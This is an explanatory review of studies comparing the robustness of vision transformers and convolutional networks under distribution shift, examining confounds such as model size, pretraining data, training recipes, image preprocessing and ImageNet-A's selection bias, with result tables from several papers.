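In *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sorted shifts by what they change in a picture. Background shifts replace the object's surroundings. Corruption shifts damage the pixels, and texture shifts replace an object's surface but keep its outline. Style shifts, such as from a photograph to a sketch, can change both texture and shape, leaving only the arrangement of the object's parts. They tested style shifts with ImageNet-R and DomainNet, which includes photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. Style was the only one of the four classes they tested with natural shifts.

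One of the four studies compared DeiT models of several sizes with BiT-S R50x1, an ordinary-width BiT with about as many parameters as DeiT-S, and pretrained all of them on ImageNet alone. Unlike the other three, it also trained a second BiT with DeiT's data augmentation, though the optimizer and number of epochs still differed from DeiT's.

Their main result was that transformers beat convolutional networks of equal or larger size by more than 5 points under most types of shift. The lead varied widely, as these results for DeiT-S and the BiT with its original augmentation show. Except for DomainNet, each result comes from only part of the test set.

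| Shift | Test | DeiT-S | BiT | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ImageNet-9 | 86.44% | 79.27% | 7.17 |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, noise | 54.98% | 35.21% | 19.77 |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, blur | 41.49% | 23.66% | 17.83 |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, weather | 57.51% | 45.49% | 12.02 |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C, digital | 62.86% | 50.04% | 12.82 |
| Texture | Stylized-ImageNet | 13.11% | 6.05% | 7.06 |
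| Style | DomainNet, average of seven pairings | 43.22% | 36.78% | 6.44 |
| Style | ImageNet-R | 25.91% | 23.46% | 2.45 |

Transformers had their smallest leads on the two natural shifts, ImageNet-R and DomainNet. Zhang and colleagues also subtracted each network's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-R this drop was about the same for both families, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that transformers have no particular advantage in going from photographs to art. On DomainNet the result depended on the fine-tuning images. DeiT-S and the BiTs had similar drops after fine-tuning on clip art or paintings, but DeiT-S did better by over 4 points after fine-tuning on photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggested that transformers make better use of what they learned from ImageNet when the later training images are photographs too.

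Giving BiT the same augmentation as DeiT raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 4 points. Most of the transformers were still more accurate, so Zhang and colleagues attributed part of their lead to architecture. They also found that the transformers relied less on backgrounds. The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6.1 points for DeiT-S and 6.7 for BiT, whereas Paul and Chen found a larger gap for the transformer. Augmentation made BiT more accurate on new backgrounds but widened its gap, so Zhang and colleagues attributed this difference to architecture too.

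### The argument for self-attention

Much of this work rests on the inference that self-attention makes transformers more robust. Transformers scored higher than convolutional networks under shift, and self-attention is the most visible difference between the two designs. The inference is plausible because a network that can use information from the whole image in every layer might be able to draw on intact evidence when part of the image is misleading or damaged. Paul and Chen argued for this explanation explicitly, as did Naseer and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues credited the architecture more generally, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not claim that attention caused the robustness they measured.

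Paul and Chen supported the inference with convolutional networks that use some form of attention, such as modules that reweight channels or summarize the whole image. Most of these did better than a plain ResNet-50, which scored 2.1% on ImageNet-A and 25.3% on ImageNet-R. The highest scores, 7.4% and 32.7%, came from an EfficientNetV2 with such a module. A small ViT trained on ImageNet scored 6.4% and 26.1%. But EfficientNetV2 differs from ResNet-50 in many ways besides the attention module, and Paul and Chen acknowledged that the networks' training differed from the ViT's, especially in regularization. It is also hard to explain why a mostly convolutional network beat the small ViT on both test sets if attention was the main cause.

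Another of Paul and Chen's experiments points to pretraining as a cause. They compared a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone with one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The pretrained version was more accurate on both ImageNet-A (21.7% versus 8.6%) and ImageNet-R (41.8% versus 28.2%). Both versions use self-attention, so it cannot explain these differences. Paul and Chen named both better pretraining and self-attention as sources of robustness, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

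Naseer and colleagues ruled out reliance on texture and position vectors as explanations for why transformers coped with hidden patches. They ruled out position vectors because a transformer without them still did reasonably well when its patches were shuffled. They also observed that attention in the later layers of DeiT-B concentrated on the visible parts of the image. They concluded that the robustness comes from a flexible receptive field, meaning that the area from which a transformer gathers information depends on the image. The attention maps fit this explanation, but they show only that attention shifts toward visible patches. Naseer and colleagues did not train a convolutional network in the same way, and such a network might have learned to cope with missing patches by other means.

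None of the four studies tested whether self-attention caused the higher scores. That would require changing the attention mechanism while keeping the rest of the network and its training the same, then measuring accuracy on shifted images. Two groups came close by narrowing the attention of trained transformers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues restricted it to nearby patches and found that accuracy declined only gradually, but they used ordinary ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the networks relied on shape or texture. Neither group reported how narrower attention affected accuracy on ImageNet-R or any other natural shift.

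### Early doubts

Some evidence already suggested that robustness could come from factors other than attention. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) studied only convolutional networks and found that increasing model and training set size made them significantly more robust to distribution shift. Simple preprocessing changes, such as a different image resolution, also helped considerably in some cases. A transformer could therefore be more robust than a convolutional network because it had more pretraining data or a better-suited resolution.

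In a late 2021 workshop paper, *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania reported preliminary evidence that convolutional networks were competitive in some cases when they were pretrained and fine-tuned in similar ways to transformers. They urged researchers to study how architecture interacts with pretraining and fine-tuning, instead of looking for an explanation in the intrinsic properties of transformers. Around the same time, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that the earlier conclusions were based on unfair experimental settings and set out to compare the two families on equal terms.

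## What made the early comparisons unfair?

According to *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, earlier studies compared networks that differed in size, training data, number of epochs and augmentation. Each of these differences is a confound because it, rather than architecture, could have produced the result. This criticism applies less to some comparisons than to others. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, for example, matched the pretraining data. Other confounds, such as how test images are resized, got little attention at the time, and one of them turned out to have a very large effect.

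### Model size

Bai and colleagues objected that researchers routinely compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with about 86 million. This favors the transformer because larger networks tend to do better under shift, even when their design is the same. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 2.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A for ResNet-50 and 6.1% for ResNet-152.

Matching the number of parameters only partly solves this. Both designs reuse their weights, a convolution at every position and a transformer on every patch, so the parameter count doesn't measure how much computation a network does. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, 307 and 305 million, and differ mainly in patch size. ViT-L/16 uses smaller patches and so processes four times as many. Paul and Chen list it at 61.6 billion operations per image, compared with 15.4 billion for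 ViT-L/32. ViT-L/16 reaches 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet and ViT-L/32 reaches 81.0%. ViT-B/16, with 87 million parameters, reaches 84.0%, which is higher than ViT-L/32 even though ViT-L/32 has more than three times as many parameters.

Pinto and colleagues point out that the convolutional network BiT-R152x4 has about four times as many parameters as BiT-R152x2 but is often only slightly better. Many of the parameters in a very wide BiT may therefore contribute little, so matching its performance with a much smaller ViT is weak evidence for transformers.

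Pinto and colleagues also tried two mathematical measures of capacity. For one, the path norm, they squared all of a network's weights, fed in an image consisting only of ones and added up the outputs. The result was 72 for the smallest BiT and 0.3 for ViT-B/16. For Swin-B, it was about 0 with ImageNet-21k pretraining and −315 without it, although the architecture was the same. They concluded that neither measure was better than the parameter count for comparing families.

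### Pretraining data

More pretraining images give a network more chances to learn about unusual views and styles, whatever its architecture. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k, its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2.2% to 11.4%. The content of the images matters too, since the same network pretrained on Places365, a collection of scenes, reached only 1.6%.

Pretraining also helps transformers, and by more than their ordinary accuracy suggests. Pinto and colleagues found that pretraining Swin-B on ImageNet-21k raised its ImageNet accuracy only from 83.1% to 84.8%, but raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 34.4% to 49.9% and its ImageNet-R accuracy from 47.2% to 59.8%. A comparison between a pretrained transformer and a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet could therefore show a lead of 10 points or more that comes from pretraining rather than attention.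 Pinto and colleagues criticize one 2021 study of corruptions for making this kind of comparison. If neither network is pretrained, the comparison can instead favor the convolutional network, because the original ViTs did poorly when trained on ImageNet alone.

### Training recipe

The usual ResNet-50 was trained with methods years older than those used for transformers. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the architecture and changed only the training, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1%, the figure for the widely used PyTorch version, to 80.4%. That 4.3-point gain is larger than the 3.7-point gap between the PyTorch ResNet-50 and the original DeiT-S.

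The longest recipe in "ResNet strikes back", A1, runs for 600 epochs instead of 90. It distorts the training images at random (RandAugment), blends pairs of images (Mixup) and pastes part of one image into another (CutMix). Because a mixed image contains two objects, the network is trained to predict whether each class is present instead of dividing 100% among the classes. The recipe also uses a newer optimizer, a smoother learning-rate schedule and more regularization. A 100-epoch version, A3, which takes 15 hours on four GPUs, still reached 78.1% accuracy.

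The improvement carried over to a mild natural shift. With A1, ResNet-50 scored 68.7% on ImageNetV2, more than the 67.0% that Recht and colleagues had measured for a conventionally trained ResNet three times as deep. The improvement did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-50 trained with the 300-epoch recipe, A2, scored 86.2% after fine-tuning, slightly below the 86.6% of the PyTorch version. Wightman and colleagues did not test ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

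Hendrycks and colleagues tested some of the training techniques that DeiT uses, one at a time, on ImageNet-A. Mixup raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 6.6%, and CutMix raised it to 7.3%. Comparing DeiT with a conventionally trained ResNet therefore favors the transformer, at least on this test.

### Outdated convolutional baselines

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and by 2021 there were better convolutional networks of the same size. One of them, Res2Net-50, has filters that work at several scales within each block. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet-A for Res2Net-50 and 19.0% for DeiT-S. The transformer's lead was about 4 points, compared with 17 over ResNet-50. They suggested that Mixup might explain the remaining lead.

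Pinto and colleagues criticize Zhang and colleagues for comparing transformers only with "extremely simple" convolutional networks. The early studies could not have included ConvNeXt, which appeared in 2022, but stronger networks than ResNet-50 were available. Using an old baseline makes the transformer look better and confuses the effect of attention with the effect of six years of other improvements.

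### Unequal ImageNet accuracy

All of these differences can also raise ordinary accuracy, which by itself predicts higher accuracy under shift. ImageNet-A exaggerates the effect because, among models more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy goes with many extra points on ImageNet-A.

Networks with similar published accuracies may not be equally accurate in the comparison itself. Paul and Chen mainly compared ViT-L/16 with BiT-R101x3, and took their nearly equal ImageNet accuracies from the papers that introduced them. But in Paul and Chen's own masking experiment, the ViT scored 83% and BiT 79% on 1,000 images before any masking. BiT's score was nearly 6 points below its published accuracy, and the margin of error for 1,000 images is about 2.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They more likely ran BiT on images of the wrong size.

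### Image preprocessing

Before a test image enters a network, the standard ImageNet procedure described by Pinto and colleagues shrinks it to 256×256 pixels, keeps the central 224×224, and normalizes the pixel values with the mean and standard deviation of the training set.

The BiT networks were made for different image settings. Kolesnikov and colleagues chose the image size separately for each task and did not crop test images. Pinto and colleagues took their networks from timm, a software library of trained image models. They describe its BiT networks as fine-tuned at 224×224, but Hugging Face, which hosts the networks, lists 448×448 pixels, no cropping, and a different normalization for both BiT-R50x1 and BiT-R101x3.

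The standard procedure therefore gives a BiT network a quarter of the pixels it would get at its listed size, cuts away about 23% of the picture, and spreads the pixel values over a range about twice as wide. It also makes objects smaller, so one that fills half the width of the picture is 128 pixels wide instead of 224. A convolutional filter covers a fixed number of pixels, so it responds to different details of the object at the two sizes.

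Pinto and colleagues tested every network both with the standard procedure and with the settings timm recommends for it. These are some of their results, in percent, with the standard procedure first:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 74.03 → 80.05 | 10.97 → 26.89 | 39.87 → 38.98 | 62.70 → 67.98 |
| BiT-R101x3 | 78.20 → 84.19 | 27.11 → 53.12 | 47.00 → 50.14 | 66.44 → 73.36 |
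| BiT-R152x4 | 78.16 → 84.49 | 30.84 → 58.52 | 47.57 → 54.06 | 67.12 → 74.36 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.01 → 77.85 | 24.17 → 23.31 | 43.15 → 43.09 | 66.25 → 65.94 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 → 84.33 | 47.08 → 46.36 | 61.54 → 61.75 | 74.28 → 74.15 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 → 85.95 | 59.52 → 58.96 | 64.24 → 64.44 | 76.65 → 76.49 |

The BiT networks gained between 16 and 28 points on ImageNet-A without any retraining, while the transformers changed by less than a point. BiT-R101x3 went from 20 points behind ViT-L/16 to 7 points ahead. (The text of the appendix gives BiT-R50x1's new ImageNet-A score as 38.98%, but in the table that is its ImageNet-R score.)

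Preprocessing can explain much of the transformers' lead on ImageNet-A, but not their lead on the renditions in ImageNet-R. With the recommended settings, BiT-R101x3 and ViT-L/16 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet and differ by less than a point on ImageNetV2, but the ViT leads by nearly 12 points on ImageNet-R. BiT-R50x1 did slightly worse on ImageNet-R with these settings than before.

Paul and Chen observe that many objects in ImageNet-A are off-center. Cropping can remove part of them, which may be one reason for the large effect on this dataset. BiT's higher ordinary accuracy must also have helped.

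The recommended settings are not neutral either, because BiT gets four times as many pixels as a ViT at 224×224. When fine-tuned at 384×384, ViT-L/16 scored 63.07% on ImageNet-A, 10 points above BiT-R101x3. The claim that the smallest BiT beats ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A has another weakness, which is that the ViT-B/16 Pinto and colleagues used reached only 78% on ImageNet, compared with the published 84%.

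Researchers cannot fully correct for image size on ImageNet-C because its makers cropped the corrupted images to 224×224 (Djolonga et al., 2021, supplement to *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*). Enlarging the images makes the objects bigger but does not restore the lost detail. Some of the ViT's lead over BiT on corruptions may therefore also come from image size.

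### Conflicting scores for one network

The preprocessing result helps explain why published ImageNet-A scores for BiT-R101x3 disagree so much. All the networks in this table have ImageNet-21k pretraining:

| Measured by | BiT-R101x3 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Chen | 10.43% | 28.10% |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Pinto and colleagues, standard procedure | 27.11% | 47.08% |
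| Pinto and colleagues, recommended settings | 53.12% | 46.36% |

Several clues suggest that Paul and Chen ran BiT at 224×224. They list 71.2 billion operations per image, while Hugging Face's *Model card for resnetv2_101x3_bit.goog_in21k_ft_in1k* lists 280.3 billion at 448×448, about four times as many for four times the pixels. Their 79% on ordinary images is close to the 78.2% that Pinto and colleagues got with the standard procedure. The two papers also report nearly identical ImageNet-9 results for BiT-R101x3, including the same 94.32% on the original images and 81.19% with same-class backgrounds, so they probably tested the same trained network.

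Image size then accounts for the difference between 27% and 53%, but not between 10% and 27%. Different scoring methods may explain the second gap. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes a procedure that ignores a network's outputs for the 800 ImageNet classes missing from ImageNet-A. A network that may choose among all 1,000 classes has more ways to be wrong. If Paul and Chen scored BiT on all 1,000 classes and Pinto and colleagues scored it on only the 200 in ImageNet-A, Paul and Chen's figure would be lower, but nobody has confirmed this.

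ViT-L/16 scored 28% on ImageNet-A in one paper and 47% in the other. Different scoring could also explain this gap, but the two groups seem to have used different trained networks, since their ViT-L/16s scored 81.7% and 90.1% on ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds. A ratio between two ImageNet-A scores means little unless the trained networks, image size and scoring are all known.

### The selection effect in ImageNet-A

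ImageNet-A has a further bias, which would remain even if researchers matched the networks in everything but design. It contains only photographs that two ResNet-50s misclassified, so it favors networks that make different errors from theirs. Suppose three networks each misclassify 2,000 of the same 10,000 photographs, and the first network's errors become a test set. The first network scores 0% on it. The second, which has a different design and shares 1,200 of those errors, scores 40%, while the third, which resembles the first and shares 1,800, scores 10%. The second looks by far the most robust, even though all three are equally accurate on the full collection.

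An ImageNet-A score therefore depends partly on how much a network's errors resemble those of ResNet-50. The way the test was built puts ResNets at a disadvantage, and probably also BiT, an enlarged ResNet. Pinto and colleagues call comparisons between ResNets and other designs on this test unfair. They add that different preprocessing is enough to weaken the filter's effect, which may be another reason BiT's scores rose so much.

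The photographs are also hard for models other than ResNets. A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.2%, and DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design that played no part in the filtering, scores about the same. Hendrycks and colleagues report that DeiT-S gets 19% of the images right. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal photographs of the same classes. The size of the penalty from the filtering is unknown. One way to estimate it would be to build a second test set from a transformer's errors and compare the rankings.

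### What counts as a fair comparison?

Researchers agree that these confounds matter, but they disagree about how to handle the training recipe. One option is to train both networks the same way, so that architecture is the only difference and must explain any gap. Bai and colleagues moved toward this by training ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 epochs each and removing three parts of DeiT's usual recipe: random erasing, skipping layers at random, and using several altered copies of each image in a batch. The two networks reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

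The networks still weren't trained identically. DeiT-S kept its own optimizer and three kinds of augmentation, because without strong augmentation it overfits and becomes much less accurate. Pinto and colleagues object that the shorter training handicapped DeiT-S, which normally reaches 79.8% accuracy, and that the results are of limited use for choosing the best model. They left each family's standard recipe unchanged to compare the networks at their best.

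Wightman and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust identical recipes. They write a network's measured accuracy as

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the noise in the measurement. The T that gives the highest accuracy for one architecture need not do so for another, so a shared recipe can favor one side. To demonstrate this, they tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 (A2) and another for DeiT-S (T2), then trained both networks with both recipes:

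| Network | ImageNet, A2 | ImageNet, T2 | ImageNetV2, A2 | ImageNetV2, T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | 68.1% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet, each network beats the other when both are trained with the recipe tuned for it. ResNet-50's lead is uncertain, however, because its average over 100 training runs with A2 was 79.7%, which would put it only 0.1 points ahead. Two other comparisons, each using the same recipe for both networks, show more clearly that the ranking depends on the recipe. With the 100-epoch A3, ResNet-50 beat ViT-S, the same architecture as DeiT-S, by 78.1% to 73.8%. With the 600-epoch A1, ViT-S was ahead by 80.6% to 80.4%. Someone who ran only the A3 comparison would have concluded that the ResNet was much better.

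Using each design's best recipe is also a problem because nobody knows what that recipe is. Before this work, published accuracies for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, so a "best" ResNet-50 from 2020 was well below what the architecture could do. The result therefore depends on how much effort researchers have put into each design. They also usually tune recipes for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which may not produce the most robust model. Switching ResNet-50 from the A2 recipe to T2 lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet but did not lower it on ImageNetV2.

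Training both networks with a shared recipe shows the effect of changing only the architecture, though the result may hold only for that recipe. Comparing networks trained with separate recipes shows which finished network a developer should choose today, but any difference could come from the training. Researchers can more safely attribute robustness to architecture if they train both designs with several recipes and the same design keeps doing better. In the experiment with recipes A2 and T2, DeiT-S did better on ImageNetV2 with both, but its lead was 1.3 points with T2 and only 0.2 with A2, which is no more than the normal variation between training runs.

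## What happens when the training recipe is matched?

Bai and colleagues tested their matched pair, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. After 100 epochs of training, DeiT-S led on all three, scoring 12.2% on ImageNet-A against ResNet-50's 3.2%. Ordinary accuracy could not explain the lead because it was almost the same for both networks, but the training recipe still could. To test that explanation, they trained ResNet-50 with more and more of the transformer's recipe.

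### Giving a ResNet the transformer's recipe

The default ResNet-50 was trained with momentum SGD, the traditional optimizer for convolutional networks. Its learning rate dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and weight decay was the only regularization. DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and its learning rate fell gradually along a cosine curve. Its training images were augmented with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix.

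Copying this whole recipe barely helped ResNet-50. Its accuracy rose from 3.2% to 4.5% on ImageNet-A and didn't improve on stylized images. But a recipe made for a transformer may not suit a ResNet, so Bai and colleagues looked for a better one in three steps.

1. They replaced the stepwise learning rate with the cosine curve. This raised ordinary accuracy by half a point and helped slightly on all three shifted tests, so they kept it.
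2. They replaced SGD with AdamW. ResNet-50 got worse on every test, so they went back to SGD.
3. They tried four combinations of the three augmentation methods. RandAugment with Mixup worked best under shift, although it lowered ordinary accuracy.

The main results, in percent, are below. For ImageNet-C, lower is better.

| Network | Recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
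|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | default | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50 | full DeiT recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine | 77.4 | 3.3 | 56.9 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, cosine, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | default | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The ImageNet-C figures are labeled mCE in the paper, but they are probably plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's, since ResNet-50 normally has an mCE of 76.7.

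DeiT-S stayed ahead of the best ResNet-50 by 5.9 points on ImageNet-A, 4.3 on ImageNet-C and 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. The best recipe removed about a third of the transformer's lead on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two tests. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe was not the main reason for the lead and described its effects as "subtle", which understates their own results.

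The search selected the winning recipe by its scores on the same tests used for the final comparison, which favors the ResNet. But it varied only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and three augmentation methods, all within 100 epochs, so a wider search might have found a better recipe. The winning ResNet-50 was also 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on ordinary images, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

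### Distillation and a hybrid network

Another way to give a ResNet the transformer's robustness is distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. If the teacher assigns probability p(k) to class k and the student assigns q(k), training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) · ln( p(k) / q(k) )

This is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Bai and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions and trained the students with the DeiT recipe.

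| Student | Teacher | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | 76.7 | 5.2 | 54.2 | 9.8 |
| DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 49.3 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S | none | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

Each student's robustness moved only a tenth to a third of the way toward its teacher's. The DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet was still far more robust than the ResNet that learned from a DeiT-S. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence that the robustness comes from the transformer's architecture.

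The experiment supports them, but not very strongly. The student learns from the teacher's predictions only on ImageNet training images, and those predictions may contain little information about how the teacher would classify a sketch or an object seen from an odd viewpoint. Two networks can agree on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones for reasons other than architecture.

They also built a hybrid by feeding the output of a late block of ResNet-18 into DeiT-Mini, a transformer with about 10 million parameters. The hybrid has about 21 million parameters, close to DeiT-S, and they trained it with the DeiT recipe. It beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than DeiT-S. They concluded that transformer blocks are essential for the higher scores.

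A gain of 1.1 points is small, however, compared with DeiT-S's 7.7-point lead over the ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe. Replacing the start of the network with convolutional layers removed most of the transformer's lead on ImageNet-A, even though the later attention layers remained. A transformer block also contains components other than attention, such as layer normalization and GELU. Bai and Xie, two of the four researchers, later helped show that a convolutional network could catch up by adopting other parts of the transformer's design.

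### Longer training and equal accuracy

Transformers usually train for longer than 100 epochs, so Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe for both families. DeiT-S now scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 scored 8.8%. They considered this comparison unfair because DeiT-S was also 1.8 points more accurate on ordinary images, so they paired each transformer with a deeper ResNet of similar accuracy.

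| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 27.9 | 38.0 | 17.9 |

DeiT-S beat ResNet-101 and DeiT-B beat ResNet-200 on all three tests. Their leads on ImageNet-A were 1.6 and 4.1 points, much smaller than the 9-point lead in the original comparison.

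Each ResNet is still 0.3 points more accurate than its partner on ordinary images, which matters on ImageNet-A because scores there rise steeply with accuracy. Linear interpolation between neighboring ResNets in the table roughly corrects for this difference. A ResNet as accurate as DeiT-S would score about 16.3% on ImageNet-A, 2.9 points below DeiT-S, and one as accurate as DeiT-B would score about 22.8%, 5.1 points below DeiT-B. By the same calculation, both transformers have an error about 3.6 points lower on ImageNet-C, and DeiT-S and DeiT-B lead by 3.5 and 4.6 points on Stylized-ImageNet. This is a crude version of effective robustness, based on three baseline models where Taori and colleagues used dozens.

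Bai and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to distribution shift. The only advantage that disappeared in their experiments was against adversarial attacks, where ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S once it adopted parts of the transformer's setup. Later writers cite the paper as a correction of early claims about transformers, as in *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, but its results on distribution shift confirmed those claims.

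### How much of this concerns natural shift?

ImageNet-A is the only one of the three test sets with natural images, and those images were chosen because ResNets misclassified them, so the transformers' lead of 3 to 5 points is weak evidence. Their leads on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet are more convincing, but both of those sets are synthetic. Bai and colleagues did not test on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

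The pairs with equal accuracy differ in size. ResNet-101 has about 45 million parameters and DeiT-S about 22 million. Larger models usually do better under shift, so the ResNet's extra size is no reason to doubt the transformer's lead. But the size difference points to a problem with the recipe. ResNet-50 reached only 78.1% after 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe, whereas Wightman and colleagues got 79.9%, the same accuracy as DeiT-S, in as many epochs with a recipe tuned for ResNets. A pair equal in both size and accuracy was therefore possible, but neither group tested the better-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A.

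The 100-epoch comparison has the opposite weakness, because the shortened recipe lowered DeiT-S's performance. With the full recipe and the same architecture, DeiT-S gained 7 points on ImageNet-A, more than either transformer's lead over a ResNet of equal accuracy.

### A larger study with the opposite ranking

Tang, Gong and colleagues matched training across 49 architectures from 15 families in *Robust ART* (2021). They concluded that convolutional networks were more robust to "natural noise" than transformers of comparable size. Alan Yuille co-wrote both papers.

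All 49 networks trained for 100 epochs with a cosine learning rate, batches of 512 images and label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. The only data augmentations were random cropping, flipping and color changes. As in the other study, the recipes differed only in the optimizer. Most convolutional networks used SGD, while the transformers used AdamW because they often fail to train with SGD.

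"Natural noise" here covers four datasets, and most of them do not measure accuracy under natural shift. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P consist of software alterations. ImageNet-O contains real photographs, but of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the task is to recognize them as anomalies. That leaves ImageNet-A. These were the five best networks on each test:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
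|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | RegNetX-6400M | ResNet-152 | Swin-B |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | RepVGG-B3 |
| ImageNet-P | ResNeXt-101 | WideResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | RepVGG-B3 | ResNet-101 |
| ImageNet-A | Swin-B | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-S | RegNetX-6400M | ResNet-152 |
| ImageNet-O | ResNeXt-101 | Swin-B | Swin-T | ViTAE-S | Swin-S |

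The Swin networks and ViTAE-S are transformers, and the others are all convolutional. Convolutional networks took every top place on the two synthetic tests, which were made with software. A transformer came first on ImageNet-A, and transformers took four of the top five places on ImageNet-O. The overall ranking of convolutional networks above transformers therefore rests mainly on the synthetic tests. The convolutional networks' lead on those tests may partly reflect ordinary accuracy, because the four most accurate networks on ordinary ImageNet were also convolutional.

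The results for individual networks show how much accuracy on ordinary images matters. With the shared recipe, ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7%, almost 10 points below ResNet-50's 76.3%, despite having more than three times as many parameters. Tang and colleagues subtract the ImageNet-C error from 100, so higher is better. The ViT scored 30.0 and ResNet-50 scored 41.4. One might expect a gap of about 11 points between networks that differ by almost 10 points before any corruption.

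On ImageNet-A the order was reversed, and the ViT scored 3.9% while ResNet-50 scored 2.1%. Because the ViT was much less accurate overall, its lead is more likely to come from the selection of images against ResNet-50 than from a better ability to recognize difficult photographs. Results for MLP-Mixer, another network in the study, support this explanation. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but mixes them with ordinary fully connected layers instead of attention. The Mixer-B/16 version scored only 62.6% on ordinary images and 26.6 on the ImageNet-C scale, yet its 2.7% on ImageNet-A was also higher than ResNet-50's score.

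### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups got nearly the same results for ResNet-50. Their transformers differed greatly, as a comparison on one scale shows (all figures in percent, with the ImageNet-C scores from *Robust ART* converted back to errors):

| Study | Network | Augmentation | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | weak | 76.9 | 57.9 | 3.2 |
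| Tang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | weak | 76.3 | 58.6 | 2.1 |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S | strong | 76.8 | 48.0 | 12.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | weak | 66.7 | 70.0 | 3.9 |
| Tang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | strong | 75.1 | 58.5 | 6.5 |

Augmentation is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Bai and colleagues kept RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix for DeiT-S. Tang and colleagues trained every network without such methods because, they said, earlier studies had used them for transformers but not for convolutional networks. Leaving these methods out hurt the transformers far more than the convolutional networks.

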